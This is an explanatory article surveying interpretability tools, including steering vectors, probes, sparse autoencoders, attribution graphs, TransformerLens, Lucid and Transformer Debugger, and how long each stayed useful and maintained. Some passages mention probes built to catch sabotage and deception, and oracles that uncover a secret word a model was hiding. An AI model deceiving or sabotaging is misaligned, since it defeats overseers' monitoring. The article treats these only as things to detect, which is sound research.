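# Shared tools and open artifacts from interpretability research: which ones outlasted the methods they were built for

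## What an interpretability surge is and what it produces

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Developers design a training process that sets millions or billions of numerical parameters. The finished network then writes text or recognises images by a procedure that nobody chose and that, for the most part, nobody understands. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) surveys the part of the field that looks for the mechanisms by which a network solves a whole class of problems. Researchers in this area hope that such knowledge will let people monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour and change how they act.

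Interpretability research moves in surges, in which many researchers take up one method at about the same time and many of them drop it for another a year or two later. A surge produces papers and also artifacts, which are things released for others to use, such as software, trained components and public websites. How a small field should assign its people depends partly on whether these artifacts stay useful after the method loses popularity. That varies a good deal with what each tool does.

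### Reading and changing a model's insides

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, and the model predicts the next token from the last list. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, passes 1,600 of them per token from one layer to the next. Researchers can study a network more directly than neuroscientists can study a brain. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Researchers outside the organization that built a model can do this only if it is open-weight, meaning they can download its trained parameters.

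The residual stream is a convenient place to look in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer reads the token's current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream at layer 10 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and what an early layer writes stays available unless a later one removes it.

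A researcher can read or change these numbers by attaching a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen point. A hook might copy the residual stream after layer 6 to disk, or set part of it to zero so that the researcher can see whether the model's answer changes.

Hooks also make steering possible. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the word "Love" and again on the word "Hate", and subtracted the Hate activations from the Love activations at one layer. The difference is a steering vector. They multiplied it by a strength $c$ and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt:

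$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$$

Given the opening "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Applying a vector built from the word "weddings" at the best layer made GPT-2-XL write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

A probe only reads. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation and returns a score:

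$$s(x) = w^{\top} h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for a text $x$, and training changes only $w$ and $b$, leaving the language model frozen. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to catch sabotage and deception, and trains them to score transcripts that contain a falsehood higher than the others. Probes take little compute, but a probe can learn whatever happens to separate its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on plain true and false statements and can perform poorly in a chat setting.

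Everything described so far requires little more than a model's activations and a way to change them. It doesn't require a theory of how the model stores concepts.

### Dictionaries and graphs

A probe finds only the concepts its builder chose to look for. To discover concepts without naming them in advance, researchers have to break activations into parts, and single neurons are poorly suited to this because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper proposes that this happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

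The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a small separate network with two halves. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $f(x)$, usually a much longer one, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned parameters. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent (many papers say "feature"). Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that its latent contributes, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. Training minimises

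$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes the total activity of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open-weight models. One of their latents responded mostly to apostrophes, and removing its contribution hurt the model's prediction of the letter "s" most. The training loss doesn't measure meaning, so a latent may not stand for one concept a person can name, and researchers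 have to check each one.

A transcoder has the same two halves but a different target. Each transformer layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes one token at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input, so the error term becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$. This lets a researcher follow a computation through the block. An earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one, on the same token, is its activation multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the transcoders' weights, not on the prompt.

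*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used this property to draw attribution graphs. It replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders and computed, for a single prompt, how strongly each active latent influenced later latents and the output. The raw graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps the most influential parts. At the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. A later review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, with researchers from five organisations, gives a clear example. On "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the open-weight model Gemma-2-2B activates latents for Texas and then latents that promote the word Austin, but the graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Such a graph describes the model with transcoders swapped in, and the original model may work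 differently, so researchers test the graph by altering latents and observing the effects.

### From image circuits to sentences about activations

The first surge in this sequence focused on image models. Around 2020, researchers publishing in the online journal Distill traced circuits, small groups of connected neurons that perform a recognisable function, through the vision network InceptionV1. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended this work to language models, starting with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Others soon looked in somewhat larger models for circuits such as the one that completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with Bob's name.

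SAEs followed in autumn 2023. An essay titled *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes what came next as a hype cycle. It credits much of the growth to Neel Nanda, who was mentoring many young researchers, and mentions Golden Gate Claude, an Anthropic demonstration in which turning up one latent made the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. Excitement peaked in 2024 and fell after setbacks that included Google DeepMind's interpretability team announcing that it was stopping work on SAEs and turning to probes.

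Attribution graphs were introduced in March 2025. Lindsey and colleagues report that, within months, the research group EleutherAI, the company Goodfire and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme had each written an implementation.

In the latest surge, researchers train language models to put activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates this by noting that the output of SAEs and attribution graphs is itself complex and needs an expert to read it. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fed one model's activations into a second model, the oracle, and asked it questions in plain English. When the first model was hiding a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM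 Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The pair is trained to minimize reconstruction error, as an SAE is, but uses a few paragraphs of English in place of the SAE's sparse list. The descriptions can contain plainly false details, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

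These surges overlap, and people may still work on a method after it has gone out of fashion. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026), for example, presents a new variety of SAE.

### The argument from leftover tools

A surge of work on one method can produce useful infrastructure even if the method disappoints. Nobody can tell beforehand which method will work, but the people trying it build the tools they need: code that extracts activations from many different models, dictionaries that would be too expensive for a student to train, and a website where anyone can look up a latent. The method may then fail to do what its inventors hoped, but whoever tries the next idea can still use these tools, so they should count as part of the surge's return. In one good example, mentioned by Lindsey and colleagues, the first release of the fellows' attribution-graph library used transcoders from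 Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind had published during the SAE surge.

The rival view is that tools stop being useful along with the models and methods they were built for. A dictionary fits one model, and researchers keep moving to newer models. Code breaks as the software it depends on changes, and the people who would repair it have left the field along with everyone else. People remember the few tools that last and forget the abandoned repositories, so they use the survivors to justify effort that should have gone elsewhere. Activation oracles lend this view some support. Karvonen and colleagues tried SAE latents as extra training material, got mixed results and left them out. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took them 10 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is too little compute to require reusing artifacts from the previous surge.

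Some facts fit both accounts. Three groups wrote much the same attribution-graph code within a few months, which looks like duplication. But the replications also reproduced many of the original findings, and agreement between separate code bases is stronger evidence than one group's results.

The defence succeeds only if later researchers needed the surviving tools enough that they would otherwise have built them themselves. The labour this saved must also be reasonably large compared with the labour that went into the surge.

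### Four kinds of output

How long an artifact stays useful depends on what it relies on. Libraries for accessing activations, such as TransformerLens and NNsight, load a model and let a researcher place hooks in it. They depend on the model's architecture and the underlying software, but not on any particular account of how models represent concepts, so the same hook can be used for a probe, a steering vector or an SAE.

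Libraries built for one method depend on many more assumptions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) wrote *circuit-tracer* because the tools for finding, displaying and checking circuits of latents were complex and scattered over several packages. A researcher with no interest in such circuits has little reason to install it.

Trained weights are the artifacts most closely tied to a particular model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set of transcoders for the Qwen-3 models, each with 163,840 latents, which take in MLP inputs after a particular normalisation step and can't be reused on another model. Training the weights can also account for much of a method's expense. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the kind of transcoder they prefer takes significant money and effort to train, which is worthwhile only over many uses. Weights need no repairs, so they can outlast a software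 library, but they fall out of use once researchers lose interest in the model they were trained for.

Users of a hosted service don't have to run anything themselves. Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting latents and graphs, needs a front end, a back end and servers, and its makers describe the effort as significant. A site can change what it offers and keep the same address, but it can also disappear if nobody pays for the servers.

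A single release often includes several of these. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library and a front end on Neuronpedia, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published training code, trained weights and an interactive demonstration together. Some parts of a release can stay in use longer than others, so each needs to be assessed separately.

### What counts as survival

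An artifact has carried over if published work or public tools from a later research agenda use it. Use by people still pursuing the original method is not enough. An artifact is stranded if nobody maintains it or nobody uses it in new work, even if anyone can still download it.

Many uses of an artifact are only partial evidence that it has outlasted its original method. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* runs its experiments on released transcoders, but it uses them to trace circuits of latents, which is what transcoders were built for. This shows that the weights are still used in 2026, but leaves open whether they are useful for other methods. Appearing as a baseline is weaker evidence still. SAEs were among the methods that activation oracles had to beat at extracting secrets, but Karvonen and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier study. Sometimes a new method is instead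 used to interpret an old artifact. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) passed SAE latents through the new text-producing models and sometimes got reasonable labels for them, though they call the experiment unscientific.

The usual measures of use show less than people expect of them. A star on GitHub, the code-hosting site, records that someone once clicked a button. Few people later remove their stars, so the count is a poor guide to how many still use a tool. Downloads track use more closely, but automated test systems may download a package again each time they run, and when other software depends on a package, people who have never heard of it download it too.

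Activity on a website can mislead in the same way. Neuronpedia once ran a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations for parts of a model, and half of the explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. The site dropped the game in early 2024 because it addressed only one part of one research question. Lindsey and colleagues report that people had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on the site, but that count includes graphs made out of idle curiosity as well as those made for experiments.

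Citations have a similar weakness. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists the circuit-tracer repository among its references, but that entry could mean that the researchers ran the code, borrowed an idea from it, or cited it as a courtesy. A methods section that names the library or the weights and explains how the experiment used them is much better evidence, and a verdict of "carried over" should rest on that. The evidence is stronger still when the researchers didn't help build the artifact, since people keep using their own tools partly out of habit.

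Even methods sections are an incomplete record of tool use, because companies use tools in work they never publish, authors leave out software they take for granted, and papers appear months after the experiments. Finding no recent use is therefore weaker evidence than finding some, though it counts for more when the repository has also gone a year without a fix.

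## Lucid, Microscope and Transformer Debugger: tools built inside company laboratories

Researchers who traced circuits in image models around 2020 needed to see what each neuron responds to. A software library called Lucid generated pictures showing this, and OpenAI used it to build Microscope, a website where anyone could look them up. In 2024 OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, which let researchers inspect the parts of a small language model in a similar way. All three tools have been out long enough to check whether anyone maintained them and whether later researchers used them.

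### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Lucid implements feature visualization, which keeps a network's parameters fixed and changes an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* (2017) used this technique to show what GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) detects at successive layers.

The program usually starts from random noise. It measures the neuron's activation, works out how a small change to each pixel would raise it, and nudges all the pixels in that direction. After a few hundred repetitions the noise may have turned into fur, or a wheel. If $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, the update is

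$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a_i(x_t) - R(x_t)\big]$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images. Without some restraint of this kind, the search tends to end in fine-grained noise that excites the neuron and means nothing to a person, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski explain in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026). Another common restraint is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern gains little if it works only at exact pixel positions.

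Lucid came from Google Research, which announced its release in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Staff at OpenAI later helped maintain it. Lucid was easy to try because its introductory tutorial, available on nbviewer, runs in a browser on Google's Colab service, where users could get a free GPU.

Feature visualizations need careful interpretation. In a 2021 study of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, OpenAI used them alongside dataset examples, the real images that activate a neuron most, and judged most of the neurons it examined in one version of CLIP readily interpretable. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions how far feature visualizations can be relied on. It reports a clear difference between them and natural images, and notes that there is no principled way to decide when to stop the optimization. For the opening figure, the researchers used whichever stopping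 point looked best, which ranged from 6 to 512 steps.

### What Microscope added

OpenAI launched Microscope in April 2020 with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models (the announcement also gives the number as nine). The models included AlexNet, Inception and ResNet (The Next Web, 2020). Besides feature visualizations, the site had dataset examples and plots of how units responded to families of synthetic images (InfoQ, 2020).

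The models and Lucid were already public, so researchers could have produced everything in Microscope themselves. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that doing so was tedious, and that the site cut the time needed to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds. The team said this speed helped it notice unexpected things, such as neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine patterns. Visualizing a whole model could also take hundreds of GPU hours, and Microscope saved other researchers from repeating that work.

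The other benefit was that every neuron had a link. If a researcher said that a certain InceptionV1 neuron detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, a reader could open all three and judge the claim. The link also identified the network, which prevented confusion when five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

OpenAI made Microscope's pictures in advance, so Microscope could run without a working copy of Lucid as long as somebody kept the site online. For the same reason, it could only show models that OpenAI had already processed.

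*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpreting image models, recommended Microscope to newcomers. OpenAI's Microscope announcement was still online in August 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the site itself still loads.

### Lucid's code and its replacement

Lucid depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's framework for building and running neural networks. The maintainers say in the README that they don't support TensorFlow 2, and they give a command for switching a Colab notebook back to version 1. They also describe themselves as volunteers who can't offer much technical help.

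The last recorded push of code to Lucid's repository was on 6 February 2023, according to the *tensorflow/lucid* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code. The owners have archived the repository, which makes it read-only, and left 85 issues open. Another list dates the last activity to 19 March 2021, so the 2023 push may have been minor, or the list may be old.

Many Lucid users could switch to Lucent, a version for the rival framework PyTorch that developers with no connection to Lucid's team began in May 2020. Lucent follows the original closely. According to Ecosyste.ms' *greentfrapp/lucent* page, a few lines of code load InceptionV1, and one call with a layer name and a number draws the chosen unit. The developers also recreated some of Lucid's tutorial notebooks.

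Lucent took over at least part of Lucid's research use. The critique *Don't trust your eyes* used it to make its pictures. More importantly, researchers also used it to study sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and visualized the latents with Lucent, after small changes to Lucent's copy of the model. Some of the latents filled gaps between the curve-detecting neurons that earlier work had found. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), which also names Lucent in its methods, found that latents in the same branch of a layer tended to share a speciality, such as colours or the body parts of animals.

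Lucent therefore carried over from the surge in image-circuits research to the surge in SAE research, but only to a limited extent, since both SAE studies used the same network that the earlier researchers had favoured. No count exists of how many people moved from one library to the other. GitHub stars are a poor measure of use, but Lucid had 4,683 in January 2025 and Lucent had 623 that April.

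Lucent probably saved only a modest amount of labour too. The core of feature visualization is a short optimization loop, and several people have rewritten it. Luna's developers built a separate package for TensorFlow 2 because Lucid didn't support that version, according to its GitHub page. Szokalski and Modrzejewski published their own code for applying the technique to image generators. Without Lucent, the SAE researchers would have lost some time, but it is hard to believe they would have abandoned the project.

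Lucent now has maintenance problems of its own. Its last recorded push was on 21 March 2025, and SourcePulse's *lucent* page, compiled about six months later, lists it as inactive, with no new issues or proposed changes in the preceding 30 days. A developer who copied it to repair it writes on GitHub that the original "seems to be abandoned". The developer reports that it no longer runs with Colab's default libraries and suspects that newer versions of PyTorch and of kornia, an image-processing library, are the cause. A copy of Lucent in another research project, stored on G-Node, requires exactly version 0.4.0 of kornia, and a requirement that strict can break a port even when its framework stays the same.

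### Transformer Debugger

Mossing, Bills and colleagues announced *Transformer Debugger* in March 2024. They were on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Researchers can use the tool to investigate why a small language model behaved as it did on a particular prompt, such as why it output one token instead of another. In its demonstration videos, the team used the tool to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name.

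A user could start without writing any code. Transformer Debugger identified which neurons, SAE latents and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) contributed to the model's choice. It displayed an automatically generated explanation of what activates each component beside it. The user could then follow the connections between components, alter one while the model ran, and see whether the choice changed. Showing neurons and latents together was useful in early 2024, when researchers were still working out how much the latents added.

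Transformer Debugger had more parts than Lucid did. The README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *openai/transformer-debugger* page lists a web application, a server that ran the model, a small library for GPT-2 and its SAEs, and collections of the text that most activated each component. Users had to install and run both the application and the server. The server also fetched data from public storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so even users who had downloaded all the code depended on those files staying online.

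OpenAI created the Transformer Debugger repository on 11 March 2024, and the last recorded push was on 4 June that year. GitHub didn't list it as archived in spring 2025, but according to awesome.facts.dev's *transformer-debugger* listing from that September, the last commit was more than a year old. The tool is no longer maintained, despite having collected more than 4,000 stars, nearly as many as Lucid.

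### Method, framework or staff

A loss of interest in the methods does not fit the dates well as an explanation for all this. Lucent appeared a month after Microscope, while image circuits were still attracting researchers, so at least some people who wanted feature visualization already wanted it outside TensorFlow. Transformer Debugger's last push came in mid-2024, the year excitement about SAEs peaked.

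People were still finding new uses for feature visualization three years after the last push to Lucid. In 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing noise in stages. They reused SAEs from an earlier project and compared pictures of single latents with pictures of the model's raw channels. One raw channel gave a jumble of eyes, paws and fur. One latent gave coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the dataset images that activated it shared that diagonal composition but no common object. They judged their pictures by eye and tuned the method on only 30 channels and 30 latents, so the results don't show how often it works.

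The share of interpretability work devoted to image models declined. Lucid optimizes an image by changing its pixels in small steps, but a prompt is made of separate tokens that can't be changed this way. *ADAPT* (2026) presents a search method for finding prompts that strongly activate an SAE latent in a language model, and an image library is of little help with that task. The move to language models probably reduced the number of people willing to repair Lucid or Lucent, even though researchers kept the underlying idea of searching for inputs that strongly activate part of a model.

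Lucid's dependence on TensorFlow 1 is the best explanation for why it stopped receiving fixes, and its README and the two replacements all support this. But the framework can't explain why Lucent, written in PyTorch, also stopped receiving fixes, and three months is too short for a change of framework to have ended Transformer Debugger.

The loss of staff more likely explains why work on Transformer Debugger stopped. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Jan Leike, one of the tool's listed contributors, left the company. The last push to the tool's repository followed within weeks. Departures may also have stalled Microscope earlier, since Chris Olah, who contributed to it, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Of the six people OpenAI credited for Microscope, only Nick Cammarata is also listed as a contributor to Transformer Debugger.

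Still, the timing doesn't prove that the departures were the cause. OpenAI may never have meant to maintain Transformer Debugger. Companies often publish research code once without maintaining it, and a team that stays together may be just as likely to do this as one that breaks up. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/clip-featurevis* page shows that OpenAI's repository for reproducing some of the diagrams in the CLIP study was created in January 2021 and last changed that March. Development of Lucent, which had no laboratory behind it, also stalled. In each case, nobody was responsible for the routine repairs the code needed.

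### A page for every unit

Microscope's basic design has been easier to keep in use than its code. By 2023 researchers could look up individual neurons in language models on several sites. *DeepDecipher* (2023) compares three of them. Neuroscope stored the 20 passages of 1,024 tokens that most activated each neuron. OpenAI's Neuron Explainer offered descriptions written by GPT-4, but for only two models. DeepDecipher covered 25 models and combined both kinds of data with graphs of the token sequences that affect a neuron. It also gave each neuron an address built from its model, layer and number. These addresses served the same purpose as Microscope's links, and programs could use them too.

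Microscope probably can't be credited with all of this. Anyone with thousands of neurons to inspect may think of giving each one a page, and none of these sites needed Microscope's pictures or code. Even for image models, a single developer, Youngjin Shin, rebuilt a good part of the original in *Feature Visualization*, a public playground with more than 1,500 units from InceptionV1. Because the idea is this easy to recreate, its spread is weak evidence that Microscope saved later developers much work.

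Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia, a later site with a page for each unit, is the clearest personal link between that site and these tools. Mossing and colleagues thank him for helping to design the part of Transformer Debugger that tests explanations. OpenAI has since worked with Neuronpedia to publish a viewer for neurons in one of its own experimental language models, this time releasing its neuron pages through an outside site. The viewer is in beta and comes with a warning to use it cautiously in research.

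## TransformerLens: a library for reading and changing activations

TransformerLens is a Python library that runs open-weight language models with hooks on their internal activations. Neel Nanda started it in 2022, three other people have since taken turns maintaining it, and contributors were still adding code in summer 2026. It has so far avoided what happened to Lucent and Transformer Debugger, where work stalled once nobody was responsible for routine repairs.

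Nanda wrote the library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. He explains in the README that there was excellent public software for training and running models, but very little for studying their insides. He based the library's core features on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for this purpose. According to ecosyste.ms, the repository dates from 26 August 2022.

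Nanda first called the library EasyTransformer. Researchers at Redwood Research used that version to trace the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in sentences like the Alice and Bob example. After the library was renamed TransformerLens, it changed in ways that broke old code, and its *Getting Started* page gives a command for installing the earlier version to run that code.

### Patching an activation

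TransformerLens downloads and loads a model by name. The `run_with_cache` method runs a prompt and returns the model's output along with every activation computed during the run. The `run_with_hooks` method takes a function and a location in the model, and replaces the activation there with the function's output. The function can add a steering vector to the activation, or it can save a copy as training data for a probe and leave the activation unchanged.

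TransformerLens puts hook points on individual activations inside a layer, so a user can change one attention head without changing the others in that layer. PyTorch's built-in hooks attach to a layer's input or output. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda turns off one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small. This raises the model's loss on a sentence, which measures how badly it predicts each next token, from 3.999 to 5.453.

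Activation patching uses both commands to find where a model holds the information it needs for a task. Nanda's example has two prompts that differ in one word. In both, John and Mary go to a store, and the text stops just before the name of the person who receives a bottle of milk. In the clean prompt, Mary gives the milk, so the correct next word is "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives it, so the correct next word is "Mary".

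To compare the two names, Nanda subtracts the model's logit for "Mary" from its logit for "John" (a logit is the raw score that the model converts to a probability). The difference is 4.276 on the clean prompt, which makes "John" about 72 times as likely as "Mary". On the corrupted prompt it is −2.738, so "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John".

Nanda caches the activations from the clean run. He then runs the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token he overwrites the residual stream with its value from the clean run. If $d$ is the logit difference, the patch scores

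$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. A patch that raised the difference to 0.769 would score 0.5. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the prompt has 17 tokens, counting a marker that the library adds at the start, so testing every combination of layer and token takes 204 short runs.

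In the early layers, only the patch at the second "Mary" matters, since no other token differs between the prompts. The information stays at that position until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final token, where the model uses it to choose a name. A researcher can then patch individual heads to find which ones do this.

The direction of the patch also affects what a researcher can conclude. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original. *How to Think About Activation Patching* notes that the two directions work about equally well on this task because both prompts use the same circuit with the names swapped. The results can differ with other pairs of prompts.

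### One transformer for every model

Nanda's original design had a single transformer class, HookedTransformer, whose settings let it reproduce many GPT-style models. Loading a model copied its published weights into this class, so every activation had the same name and shape whichever model it came from. In the demonstration notebook, Nanda finds induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence) in GPT-2 small. He then repeats the analysis on DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers, by changing little more than the model's name.

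The drawback was that someone had to reimplement each new architecture in TransformerLens. A small mistake could produce a model that loaded without errors but behaved differently from the original, which most people run through Hugging Face's Transformers library. A researcher's explanation of a circuit in the TransformerLens version might then not apply to the original model.

Version 2.8.1, from October 2024, corrected one such mistake in a setting for Llama 3.1, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. Llama models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its vectors, and the library had the wrong base for calculating the angles. The notes for version 2.9.0, released three weeks later, report that a number of models now behaved more as they did in Transformers. Version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotations again and was released between February and May 2025, going by the dates in piwheels'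 *transformer-lens* listing.

New models also arrived faster than volunteers could add them. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, the 2024 release announcement, Meyer wrote that missing models were one of the most common complaints from users. Many people didn't know how to add a model, and those who did had trouble getting its logits to match Hugging Face's. Meyer listed several possible remedies, including a general wrapper around Hugging Face models. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the final solution, but the project released such a wrapper two years later.

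### Same predictions, different activations

HookedTransformer made another change that is harder to notice. By default it rewrote a model's weights on loading, in ways that left the predictions alone but simplified the analysis. GPT-2 applies an operation called LayerNorm each time a layer reads from the residual stream. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}} \odot w + b$$

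where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $w$ and $b$ are a learned scale and bias. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The next step multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $B$. If $z$ is the vector before scaling, then

$$(z \odot w + b)\,W + B = z\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + (B + bW)$$

Folding absorbs the scale and bias into the new matrix and the new $B$, so neither appears separately on the right-hand side. According to the *Further comments* file in the repository, it never makes sense to think of $w$ and $W$ as separate objects.

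HookedTransformer also centered the weights that write to the residual stream, so that everything they write has a mean of zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean before any layer can use it, so the model never misses it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation describes these steps and two more, each of which changes something different:

| Step | What changes inside the model | What stays the same |
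|---|---|---|
| Fold the LayerNorm scale and bias | The vector that enters the next matrix | The logits |
| Center the weights that write to the residual stream | The residual stream, which loses its mean | The logits |
| Center the output matrix | All the logits for a position, by the same amount | Probabilities and logit differences |
| Fold the value biases in attention | The output of each head | The combined output of the attention layer |

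Folding passes the final LayerNorm's bias through GPT-2's output matrix, which reveals a fixed bonus or penalty for each word in the vocabulary. "John" gets 2.90 and "Mary" gets 1.60, which would make "John" 3.7 times as likely as "Mary" if everything else were equal. This probably helps explain why GPT-2 scored "John" above "Mary" in the clean prompt by more than it scored "Mary" above "John" in the corrupted one. The patching score isn't affected, because the bonus is the same in every run and cancels out.

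The trouble starts when a researcher brings in a probe or an SAE that someone else trained on the unprocessed model. Suppose a residual stream has only three entries, (3, 1, 2). Their mean is 2, so after centering they become (1, −1, 0). LayerNorm gives the same result for both vectors, and the model's prediction doesn't change. But a probe that reads only the first entry returns 3 in one case and 1 in the other. In general, centering changes the score of a linear probe with weights $v$ to

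$$v^{\top}(h - \bar{h}\mathbf{1}) + c = v^{\top}h + c - \bar{h}\sum_i v_i$$

so the probe is safe only if its weights sum to zero. An SAE's encoder is exposed to the same shift, which can turn latents on or off. The software has no reason to raise an error, since the vectors still have the right shape. Checking that the model's output matches the original won't catch the problem either.

This mismatch mainly affects GPT-2 and other models that use LayerNorm. Llama and Gemma use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, so centering would change their predictions and has to stay off. Folding the scale alone doesn't change the residual stream, so a probe on the residual stream still works, though one trained on the input to a later matrix may not. Users could also load any model without processing.

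It is unclear how much the centering helped, and *Further comments* admits it has no explanation for why removing the mean is useful. Folding also can't remove the division in LayerNorm, which depends on the whole vector and complicates analysis the most. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a post from 2024, describes a more drastic approach, retraining the model to work without LayerNorm, and includes code for loading the result into TransformerLens.

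Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to GPT-2 XL. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they report that it eliminated the disagreement between two measures of how strongly an attention head directly affects GPT-2 small's output. They also expected it to improve attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, but saw no improvement on prompts like the John and Mary pair.

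### Maintainers and money

Nanda handed over the library early. The TransformerLens package page for version 1.6.1 lists Joseph Bloom as maintainer. Bloom later wrote SAELens, a library for SAEs, and now leads model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* profile.

At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years of experience, to take over. Meyer started part-time in April. In his first month, the project merged around 30 proposed changes from about 20 people, many of whom had waited a long time for a reply. He also found that code written for version 1.0 might fail on version 1.17 because earlier contributors had renamed parts of the library without warning. He didn't think tracking down every case was worth the time. From version 2.0 on, the project promised to remove features only in a new major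 version.

By 2025 Meyer had a working prototype of the wrapper but needed money to finish it, so he applied on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid for the first two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development through the end of the year.

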